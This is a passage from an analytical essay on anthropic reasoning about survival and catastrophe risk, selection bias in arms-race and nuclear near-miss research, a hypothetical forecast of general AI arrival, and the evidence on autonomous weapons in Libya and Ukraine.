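A person who finds herself living after a cold war can rule out the worlds that never had one and the worlds that it destroyed. The prior probability of a surviving high-risk world with a cold war was 1/4 × 1%, or 0.25%, and that of a low-risk one was 1/4 × 90%, or 22.5%. Under SSA, she also considers her chance of being born after the war, but this is 50% in both cases. The odds are therefore 90 to 1 in favor of the lower risk, and the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 1.1%.

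Under SIA, she gives the higher risk a probability of only 43.6% before she knows when she lives, because worlds that go extinct contain fewer people. Survival then changes her view less than it does under SSA, and she again ends with odds of 90 to 1. The two rules agree because every world that is still possible contains the same number of people. Someone who believed in the shadow would stay at even odds, which neither rule supports here.

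The 99% and 10% are Taylor's assumptions, so the 90 to 1 ratio doesn't measure how dangerous the real Cold War was. Taylor also reports Michael Vassar's argument that a real nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. If such wars were very likely, a typical person would live after one and find evidence of it. This makes the absence of nuclear war since 1945 fairly ordinary evidence about the risk of one, because most possible nuclear wars would have left people to observe them.

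### Two corrected estimates

The dispute affects published estimates of natural risk. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall tried to find an upper limit on the yearly chance that natural causes will make humanity extinct. If this chance is μ, the probability of humanity lasting t years is e^(−μt). Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long would be a one in a million event if μ were about 1 in 14,000, but almost certain if μ were 1 in 100 million. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one.

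They worried that this was misleading. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing or science, and nobody could have studied the record of human survival before then. To allow for this, they took it as given that humanity had lasted long enough to produce observers, and asked how much evidence its survival since then provides. If observers appeared 20,000 years ago, only those 20,000 years count, and the odds fall from a million to 1 to about 4 to 1. If they appeared only recently, survival provides no evidence.

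Thomas objects that lasting long enough to produce observers is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humans have survived for 200,000 years and became observers at some point during that time. How quickly they became observers doesn't depend on the rate of asteroid impacts or eruptions, so it multiplies the likelihood of every extinction rate μ by the same number, and the odds go back to a million to one. The correction matters less in practice than this suggests, because Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues found a large bias unlikely if observers could have appeared early.

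Thomas similarly corrects Tegmark and Bostrom, who used the Earth's late formation as evidence but took the survival of the region around it as given. If one instead counts all 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as time without vacuum decay, the 95% lower limit on the average interval rises from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. If Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence, Tegmark and Bostrom weakened their limit by trying to avoid a bias.

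### Dangers that came before any observers

Taylor's conclusion that SSA and SIA agree depends on there being only one inhabited planet. Suppose instead that the universe has a vast number of planets like the Earth, that all of them face the same chance of a sterilising catastrophe, and that observers take billions of years to evolve. SSA and SIA then disagree about survival just as they do about how easily intelligence evolves. Under SSA, with all observers as the reference class, survival is no evidence about the chance of catastrophe, because whatever that chance is, all observers live on planets that escaped catastrophe.

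SIA implies the opposite. Thomas also rejects the anthropic shadow here, because he keeps ordinary reasoning about chance separate from questions about how many observers exist. This separation is reasonable, but someone committed to SSA could reject it.

Even under SSA, the shadow nearly disappears if many observers live in places that the danger doesn't threaten. Suppose half of all planets are immune and the rest all have the same chance of surviving, either 10% or 1%. People on the planets that survived the danger make up 9.1% of all observers in the first case and 1% in the second. Finding oneself among them favours the 10% chance by 9.2 to 1, close to the 10 to 1 that Jill would get by watching a single planet. The shadow is therefore most plausible for a danger like vacuum decay, which no planet could be immune to. A follower of SSA has a good reason to use Tegmark and Bostrom's method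 for that danger.

The shadow is also weaker if observers were already alive when the danger began. In an EA Forum discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter, Trammell, considered a planet where people live in one period and, unless a catastrophe kills everyone, in a second. The risk of catastrophe is either 50% or 10%, with equal prior probability. Someone alive in the second period should assign a 36% probability to the higher risk under both SSA and SIA. Lukas Finnveden added a second planet with the same risk, which raised the figure under SSA to 39%, and with a very large number of planets it would be 41%. These figures are all below the 50% prior, so survival is still evidence of the lower risk, though under SSA it is slightly weaker evidence when there are more planets.

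Trammell attributed this remaining difference to the doomsday argument, which uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably end fairly soon, since otherwise people alive now would be unusually early. SSA favours the higher risk even in the first period, before there is any survival to observe, so the inability of dead people to make observations doesn't explain the difference.

The full shadow requires the probability to stay at 50%, which would take a very large number of planets and a reference class that includes only people from the second period. Finnveden called such a choice "pretty wild" and noted that Ćirković and his colleagues never argue for it. It is also unclear how to define this class on Earth. Crisford asks whether it should contain observers who live 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after language appeared.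 He points out that Bostrom himself, in *Anthropic Bias*, trusts anthropic conclusions only if they don't depend much on the choice of reference class.

The blogger Scott Alexander concluded that the anthropic shadow might still be real, but that it would be about as weird as the other anthropic paradoxes. Trammell expected most people to reject any rule that supported it once they saw what else the rule implied.

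### Turchin's defence

Alexey Turchin and two anonymous coauthors defend the shadow at greater length in *A Pin and a Balloon*. They accept that SIA is a strong argument against extreme claims, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, but argue that it is compatible with a weaker shadow. In one example, 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and another 10 are certain to survive. About 100 risky planets survive alongside the 10 safe ones, so a typical observer still lives on a risky planet.

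The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that survival is poor evidence. The odds that a given planet was risky were 1,000 to 1 at the start and are 10 to 1 among the survivors. Survival shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 100, as it should if it is treated as evidence. Observers still probably live on a risky planet because risky planets were so common to begin with, and a Bayesian prior would already include that.

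Turchin also suggests that the conditions life needs may bring some dangers with them. Impacts may have brought the Earth its water and probably created the Moon, and a later one killed off the dinosaurs and made room for mammals. If every habitable planet needs a dangerous supply of asteroids, observers can't come from a safe planet. This could be a good reason to expect impacts, but it comes from knowledge about planets, which Jill could use as well as Jack.

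Another part of the defence is Turchin's argument that the reference class should include only people who can understand ideas like the anthropic shadow. This leaves out almost everyone who lived before the late twentieth century, so humanity's earlier survival would predate any observers of the right kind. But this would have the strange result that a geologist who had never heard of the anthropic shadow could count the Earth's long survival as evidence, and would have to stop after reading about it, although she had learned nothing new about volcanoes.

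The most practical claim in *A Pin and a Balloon* is that the anthropic shadow may hide how fragile the Earth is. A balloon that has been filling for a long time may be so full that a small prick would burst it. Turchin fears that a disastrous change in the climate may likewise be overdue, and that human emissions could trigger it. About 55 million years ago, the Earth warmed by around 8°C and later cooled. Turchin doesn't find this reassuring, because nobody would be here to study the warming if it had run out of control.

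If survival counts as evidence, the Earth's recovery is some reassurance about warming of that kind. But Turchin also notes that the continents were in different places then and that present warming may be faster. Those differences are a good reason to be careful about relying on the recovery, and would be just as good a reason for a Martian forecaster. The miles a driverless car drove on its old software have the same limitation.

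### If general AI killed everyone on arrival

The anthropic shadow matters for general AI only if the AI's arrival could kill everyone, because any survivors would know that it had arrived. The following calculation, which none of the authors above makes, shows how much the dispute could change a forecast in the extreme case where general AI would certainly kill everyone as soon as it arrived.

Suppose the arrival rate of general AI is either 1% or 5% a year, with equal prior probability. The chance of seventy years without general AI is 0.99^70, or 49%, at the lower rate and 0.95^70, or 2.8%, at the higher rate. If survival counts as evidence, the seventy years favour the lower rate by about 18 to 1. If people must take their survival as given, seventy years without general AI are certain at either rate, because nobody could have seen anything else, and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

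The forecast chance that general AI arrives in the next ten years is 11% if the odds are 18 to 1 and 25% if they are even.

The effect is much smaller if general AI might leave survivors. The table shows how strongly the seventy years favour the lower arrival rate if we take survival as given. If we counted survival as evidence, the ratio would be 18 to 1 in every row.

| Chance that arrival kills everyone | Odds for a 1% rate over a 5% rate, taking survival as given |
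|---|---|
| 0% | 18 to 1 |
| 10% | 17 to 1 |
| 50% | 12 to 1 |
| 90% | 4.1 to 1 |
| 99% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 |

The anthropic shadow can therefore remove most of the evidence only if the forecaster is almost certain that general AI would kill everyone. It also means that someone who became more pessimistic about the danger of general AI would have to expect it sooner, even if they had learned nothing about the progress of research. This is odd, because how dangerous general AI is and when it will arrive should be separate questions.

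The figure of 18 to 1 is better for most purposes. People were alive before AI research began and throughout the seventy years, so the exception for dangers that came before any observers doesn't apply. SSA could reduce the figure if there were a great many civilisations like ours. If their populations were constant and the reference class included only people who had lived since their civilisation began AI research, the odds would be 3.6 to 1. This reduction comes from the doomsday argument, and including earlier generations in the reference class would bring the odds back towards 18 to 1.

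The *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* essay extends the anthropic shadow to future events that might delay general AI. But the past seventy years are evidence only about the arrival rate of general AI, so even odds as high as 18 to 1 are no evidence that it would be safe.

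## What do past arms races show about the arrival and the danger of a decisive weapon?

Historians mostly identify arms races by their outcomes. A race that ended in a war or a famous weapon has a large literature, while one in which two countries bought more ships for ten years and then stopped may have none. The best-known cases can therefore make arms races look faster and more dangerous than they usually are. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, suggests that a race produces a decisive weapon within a few years, and the world wars suggest that races end in disaster. Fuller records weaken both conclusions, although arms races and war remain linked after most corrections for this selection bias.

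### Do arms races end in war?

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 disputes between great powers. He multiplied the rates at which the two sides had been expanding their forces before each dispute, so the result was high only if both had been arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes (82%) that came after an arms race by this measure, and three of the other 71 (4%).

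Weede (1980) and later critics objected that the two world wars accounted for most of the link Wallace had found between arms races and war. His method split a war between alliances into pairs of opposing countries, so one war with three countries on each side could count as nine.

Diehl (1983), in another article called *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the coding and the measure of a race, and the link disappeared. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no build-up before them. The second figure is weaker evidence against a link than it looks, because build-ups were rare. In one version of the comparison, 73 of 86 disputes (85%) had no build-up beforehand, so about 85% of the wars should have had none either if build-ups made no difference. In that version, 3 of the 13 disputes with a build-up became wars, compared with 9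 of the 73 without one. If build-ups had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) combined several measures of an arms race with several sets of disputes, and found a positive link between races and escalation to war in all of them. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one of the larger samples, 14 of 53 disputes (26%) became wars after a race, compared with 17 of 204 (8%) without one. The 26% is still far below Wallace's 82%.

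All three studies start from disputes, which creates a problem that better coding can't fix. If an arms race frightens both sides so much that they avoid a dispute, the race never enters the sample. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals race and another 100 don't. The racing pairs have 20 disputes, of which eight become wars, and the others have 60 disputes, of which 12 become wars. A study of disputes would find that racing doubles the chance that a dispute becomes a war, from 20% to 40%. Yet only eight of the racing pairs go to war, compared with 12 of the others.

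In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed, so they could check whether races prevented disputes. They found that disputes and wars were both more likely when rivals raced. Counting only the races that led to disputes could have hidden a deterrent effect, but in this case it apparently didn't. It is harder to tell whether the races caused the wars, because countries that expect to fight each other have a good reason to arm. Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for such hostility, but no model can allow for all of it.

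Counting arms races instead of disputes gives a war rate of 38%, or 5 of 13. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, listed 13 races since 1840, and the Federation of American Scientists added their outcomes when it reprinted his essay in 1987. By its count, five had ended in war, three had ended in arms control, and four had petered out. The last, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still running and has since ended without a war.

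This figure depends on debatable choices. The federation classified the naval race between Britain and Germany as having petered out in 1912, although the two countries were at war by 1914. Counting that race as ending in war would raise the share to 46%.

The federation also noted that the races that ended in war lasted about five years on average and those that petered out about 20, and took this as some support for Huntington's view that longer races are safer. But four of the five races that ended in war began in 1934 and stopped when the Second World War reached the countries involved, so they amount to little more than one observation. Huntington also thought that races to build better weapons were safer than races to build more of them, which would be reassuring about decisive weapons. The list can't test that either, because its wars all date from 1914 or 1939–41.

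### Allison's sixteen rivalries

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, selected his cases by the balance of power. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a major rising power challenged a major ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The name comes from the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison uses the cases to warn about the United States and China.

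Even if Allison had drawn his 16 cases at random, the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 16 would run from 48% to 93%. But Hanania (2021) and Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, both object that the list itself suffers from selection bias. A rising power that fights the leading power is easy to recognise as a challenger, while one that grows rich without a fight may look like a trading partner and never be considered as a case.

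If Allison found all the wars but only one in three of the peaceful cases, there were really 12 of each, and 50% of the cases ended in war. If he found only one in nine of the peaceful cases, 25% ended in war.

In *Resources and Methodology*, the Belfer Center replies that the file covers the entire universe of cases, which would rule out selection bias. This is hard to accept while it is also reviewing additional cases for a second phase of the project. Allison had already swapped one peaceful case for another between a 2015 article and his 2017 book. The count stayed at 12 wars in 16 cases, but the swap suggests that his definition doesn't determine which peaceful rivalries belong on the list. Hanania also criticises the project's definitions as unclear.

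All 12 wars on the list began before anyone had an atomic bomb. The two later rivalries, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between reunified Germany and its neighbours Britain and France, were peaceful. This is consistent with nuclear weapons preventing war between great powers, but two cases are far too few to show that they do, and the second hardly resembles an arms race.

### How quickly does a race deliver a weapon?

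The Manhattan Project is the standard example of a race that produced a weapon quickly. The US Army took over the work in the summer of 1942, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico about three years later, on 16 July 1945. The bomb took almost four years if counted from October 1941, when President Roosevelt approved the atomic programme, and almost 12 if counted from September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction.

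The Manhattan Project was the only one of several wartime atomic weapons projects that succeeded. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all did some work on atomic weapons, but none of them had a bomb when the war ended.

Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) gives a fuller record. He counts 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a programme and ten that acquired weapons. Another well-known dataset, which Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published in 2004, starts in 1945, so it omits Germany's wartime failure although it includes the American success.

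The following calculation shows how much the failures matter. It uses rounded dates, some of which historians dispute, so only the rough size of the differences is meaningful. From the start of serious work, the first weapon or test took about three years in the United States, four in the Soviet Union, five each in Britain and South Africa, six in France, nine each in China and Israel, ten in India, 15 in Pakistan and 26 in North Korea. Seven well-known efforts stopped without a weapon, after about three years in Germany, eight in South Korea, ten in Iraq, 12 each in Argentina and Brazil, 23 in Sweden and 33 in Libya. Datasets differ on whether some of these, such as Sweden's and Argentina's, were full weapons programmes.

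| How the analyst treats the seven that stopped | Typical wait for a weapon |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | mean of 9 years, median of 7.5 |
| Adds their years of work and assumes a constant rate | mean of 19 years |
| Treats them as censored (Kaplan–Meier) | median of 10 years |
| Assumes they would never have succeeded | median of 15 years |

Leaving out the failures roughly halves the average wait. The right median depends on why the seven stopped. South Korea gave up under American pressure and Iraq lost a war, so their technical prospects may have been no worse than those of countries that continued. Treating them as censored is therefore reasonable. Germany stopped largely because its officials thought a bomb would take too long, and treating cases like that as censored makes the Kaplan–Meier estimate too optimistic.

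None of these averages describes the wait for a weapon that nobody has built before. After August 1945, every other government knew that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union also had detailed information from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The record contains one first arrival and nine later ones. A country trying to build something new can't copy a rival, so the later waits probably underestimate how long it would take, even after correcting for failures.

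Governments also tend to pay for a crash programme once scientists have persuaded them that a weapon is feasible. The quick results then partly reflect how much was already known, and anyone who credits them entirely to the race will overestimate how much racing can speed up a less mature technology. A race can also fail to produce a weapon. American engineers worked on a nuclear-powered bomber from 1946 until President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961, by which time it had cost about a billion dollars. In 1958 *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviets were already flying one.

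### Races against an opponent who wasn't running

Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, argues that the two most famous American weapons races of the mid-twentieth century were based on similar mistakes. He draws mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation.

Szilard kept his idea of a chain reaction secret for years because he feared what others would do with it. German scientists then discovered fission, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein, both refugees from Nazi Germany, wrote to Roosevelt to urge an American effort because they thought Hitler might get the bomb first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale programme. It expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the materials and workers elsewhere.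 The Manhattan Project was only just starting, so for almost its entire length the Americans were racing a country that had already decided not to make a serious attempt.

The "missile gap" followed a similar pattern. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, a report to President Eisenhower warned that the United States was falling behind. Ellsberg recalls that the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg and a colleague at RAND, both in their twenties, didn't join its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. According to Ellsberg, a secret estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty.

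Belfield thinks that fear of Germany may have brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade, and that the missile gap may have brought forward the build-up of intercontinental missiles by about five years. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American national income, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The argument is plausible, but nobody can check the estimate of a decade. British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Britain or the Soviet Union would probably have pursued one after the war anyway, so without the fear of Germany the bomb could have been delayed by much less than a decade.

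If Belfield is even partly right, the bomb's arrival date is a poor measure of how hard it was to build, because the date also depended on what a few scientists believed about Germany. Work continued even after the Americans had strong evidence, by late 1944, that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

Belfield chose these cases because people were wrong about being in a race, so the cases can't show how often people make that mistake. He acknowledges that people also err in the other direction. Some American officials expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they took four years. He advises finding out whether a rival is racing before starting to race, and he worries that people who fear general AI will one day push a government into a race against an opponent that isn't trying to build it.

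### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Estimating the danger of a decisive weapon requires a separate record, which begins when the weapon arrives. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb 21 days after the first nuclear test, and Nagasaki three days later. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

Survival counts as ordinary evidence here, and by the rule of three, 81 years without nuclear war put its constant yearly rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. That bound is still compatible with a high risk. The chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 98% at a yearly rate of 3.7%, and 63% at a rate of 1%. A 1% rate would produce 81 years without nuclear war 44% of the time, and the record since 1945 favours a rate of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about 2 to 1.

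Even the figure of 81 years is open to question. Analysts who begin counting after Nagasaki exclude the only two uses of the bomb in war. Only one country had the bomb until the Soviet test in 1949, so the first four years provide no evidence about war between two nuclear powers. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because the world's stock of warheads rose to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000.

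### What near misses add

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. Near misses seem to offer more information than a count of zero catastrophes, and the best-known examples come from two years.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If he was right, that crisis alone added 0.4% to 0.6% to the average annual risk of war over the 81 years, though such a war might not have become nuclear. During the crisis, American ships dropped small warning charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

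In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signaled that five American missiles were incoming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. How close the incident came to war is unclear. A different officer might have passed on the warning as genuine, but Soviet leaders would still have had to decide to fire, and their ground radar would have shown no missiles.

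On its own, the number of near misses barely changes the upper bound on the yearly chance of nuclear war. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by the British think tank Chatham House, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. If none of them led to war, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such an incident does so is 21%. Thirteen incidents in 81 years is 0.16 a year, and multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 3.3% a year on the chance of war. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018), by Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett, lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars. Using 60 incidents lowers the bound on escalation to 4.9% per incident but raises the number of incidents per year, so the yearly bound is 3.6%. Both yearly bounds are close to the 3.7% from counting quiet years.

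Near misses help in estimating the risk of nuclear war only if someone can judge how close each one came. If each of the 13 had a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the average risk was 1.6% a year, and the world had a 25% chance of avoiding war every time. If each had a 1% chance, the risk was 0.16% a year and the chance of avoiding war was 88%. Choosing between these figures requires knowledge of the safeguards, such as who else had to approve a launch and what they would have seen.

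### The incidents nobody has heard about

Governments keep many of these incidents secret, and the details can take decades to come out. Orlov's account of the torpedo reached a wide audience at a conference in Havana in 2002, 40 years after the crisis. American officials learned only in 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons during the crisis and could have used them against an invasion.

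This delay makes the recent past look safer than it was. Suppose that a serious incident has happened every four years since 1945 and that each stays secret for 30 years. A researcher in 2026 would know of about 13, all from before 1996, and might conclude that incidents happened only once every six years and have now stopped. The researcher can avoid both errors by dividing the number of known incidents by the 51 years whose secrets have come out, instead of by all 81.

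Secrecy also varies between countries, so historians know much more about American incidents than about Chinese, Pakistani or Israeli ones. When India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, the world found out within days, but only because the missile had landed there.

Records released later can also weaken the case that an incident was a near miss. In November 1983, NATO's Able Archer exercise simulated the start of a nuclear war. An American intelligence review from 1990, released in 2015, concluded that Soviet leaders may have genuinely feared an attack. But the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, using archives from the former Eastern bloc, that they had not expected one. Dramatic stories attract attention long before anyone can check them, so a list of near misses may include some incidents that were not very close to war and leave out others that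 were.

### Published estimates of the risk

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the chance that one side would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its missiles. They based the estimate on the rate of serious false alarms, the chance that one happens during a crisis, and the chance that leaders respond by firing. Their average was about 2% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that such a war could start only during a crisis, the average fell to about 1%.

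The interval is wide because no leader has ever launched missiles in response to a false alarm, so no one knows much about how likely that last step is. The absence of a war started by a false alarm does at least rule out the top of the range as a description of the past, since a constant rate of 7% a year would have given less than a 1% chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without one.

More recent forecasts are lower. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. This question is narrower because it excludes small nuclear wars. Eighty-one years without such a disaster would be 82% likely at the experts' rate and 96% likely at the superforecasters',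 so the historical record barely helps decide between the two estimates.

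## What can be inferred from the record of autonomous weapons so far?

The record of autonomous weapons is fairly good evidence that they arrived quickly, but almost no evidence that they are unlikely to start a war. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armies have probably used a few AI-guided weapons of this kind, but only in wars that were already under way. The date of the first autonomous weapon is uncertain by more than forty years, because it depends on which weapons count and whose account one believes.

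### The forecast of 2015

In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), AI and robotics researchers predicted that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law, a forecast that can now be checked. They also warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable".

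The first forecast is easier to satisfy than it sounds. It was about feasibility, so it could come true even if no army ever used such a weapon. It also gave no exact date, so nobody could call it wrong until about 2035, two decades after it was made.

The researchers counted a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention. Their letter (copy published by Stop Killer Robots, 2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and eliminates people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions for those.

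On a wide reading, this definition includes weapons that were already decades old, which would mean the forecast was true before anyone made it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun entered service around 1980. Once sailors switch it to automatic, it detects incoming missiles by radar and fires at them without waiting for an order. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Manufacturers and armed forces describe these functions openly, so nobody doubts that they exist.

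The researchers presumably meant newer weapons that use AI to recognise targets, including people. On that reading, the letter made a real forecast, but the evidence that it came true is much harder to check.

### Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that, during an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone. The full passage, which ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces, does not make clear which of the two attacked the soldiers. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but this describes only what they could do.

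The Kargu-2 can fly either autonomously or under manual control (KPBS 2021). Its wreckage would look much the same in both cases, so finding it on the battlefield doesn't show whether an operator chose the target. The head of STM, its manufacturer, later denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the panel published nothing that refutes him.

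The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that these weapons killed anyone. Many news stories were less careful on this point. In Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, a researcher said that weapons with some autonomy had existed for a long time, but that autonomous weapons incorporating AI might be new.

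### Ukraine

Most of the AI in Ukraine's drones takes over only after a person has chosen the target. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following it even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, found that autonomous navigation makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. Its research included dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. It still identified no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and engage targets independently, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026).

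Outside observers can find it hard to tell whether a person chose a weapon's target. A weapons analyst quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto targets as they found them, which sounds fully autonomous. But a former drone operator quoted in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* said that the Hornet is linked to its operator by satellite and has a function that finishes the attack if the link fails. He said that all the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in control. Both accounts could be accurate if crews use the drone in different ways.

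The case closest to the letter's example is a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described it to *New Scientist* at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front, where they switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked any people they found. The drones sent back no video, and according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the evidence that they killed anyone was bodies later seen using piloted drones.

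This is weak evidence, because Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living and soldiers near Chasiv Yar were dying from many other causes. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has separately said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous weapon. His statement makes it more believable that some test took place, but it doesn't establish that the test killed anyone.

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes how a small drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others. They found cameras and a small computer made by Nvidia, but no antennas. The computer's contents weren't encrypted, so the investigators could see stored images of the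 terrain. They could also read code that they said showed what the drone had learned to attack, such as propane tanks.

The missing antennas make a remote pilot unlikely, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The images and code distinguish that kind of drone from one that selects its own targets, but the only people known to have examined them work for a country at war with Russia. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but this doesn't show what they were doing. Still, several kinds of physical evidence point the same way, which is more than investigators had in Libya.

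Even if the investigators are right, people could disagree about whether the weapon was autonomous. Its operators chose the petrol station, and the drone chose what to hit there. The drone selected its own target if that means a propane tank, but if it means the station, the drone resembled a cruise missile that steers itself over the last stretch to a target chosen by humans. The best-documented attack is therefore a borderline case, and the evidence for the attack that best fits the definition comes mostly from one manufacturer.

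### When did they arrive?

The table shows how the date changes with the definition.

| What counts as arrival | Earliest case | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon that picks and attacks targets once switched on | Around 1980, 35 years before the letter | Makers and armed forces |
| Combat use of a weapon said to find targets with AI | March 2020, 5 years after | A UN panel, without establishing how operators used it |
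| Deaths caused by drones that searched for people | About mid-2024, 9 years after | One drone maker |
| Deaths caused by a drone that chose its exact target, with physical evidence | July 2026, 11 years after | Ukrainian investigators |
| Widespread use | Not yet | |

The 2015 forecast holds up well on the three middle definitions, if one accepts the evidence for at least one of them. Widespread use is still censored at 11 years. Activists say that armies have used such drones in a few instances but have not rolled them out widely, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The letter is modest evidence that AI researchers can predict weapons a few years ahead, because it is only one forecast and the Harpy had already shown that a machine could look for its own targets.

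Secrecy makes autonomous weapons seem to have arrived later than they did. Kokhanovskyy's test stayed out of the news for about two years, so a list of autonomous attacks compiled in 2025 would have left it out. An army has little reason to announce a new weapon, and a successful attack can destroy the evidence. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia never exploded, so investigators recovered their computers intact. This is a little like Wald's problem in reverse, because the drones that failed are the easiest to study.

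Suppose that only one autonomous attack in 40 leaves a computer that investigators can find and read. There would then be a 60% chance that none of the first 20 attacks left one. The first confirmed attack would probably come well after the first actual one, even if nobody tried to hide anything.

Definitions can also make the first autonomous weapon seem to have arrived later than it did. Few people today think of the Phalanx as a killer robot, although it fits the letter's wording. If people stop counting each kind of autonomous weapon once it becomes familiar, the first "true" one will always seem to be recent or still to come.

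Publicity can make an event seem better documented than it is. Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light* called the 2024 test the first confirmed death from a fully autonomous weapon, while Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) said it would be a first "if confirmed". These reports and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) all go back to the same interview, so a reader who treated them as three independent sources would be far too confident that the deaths happened.

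### Is there an arms race?

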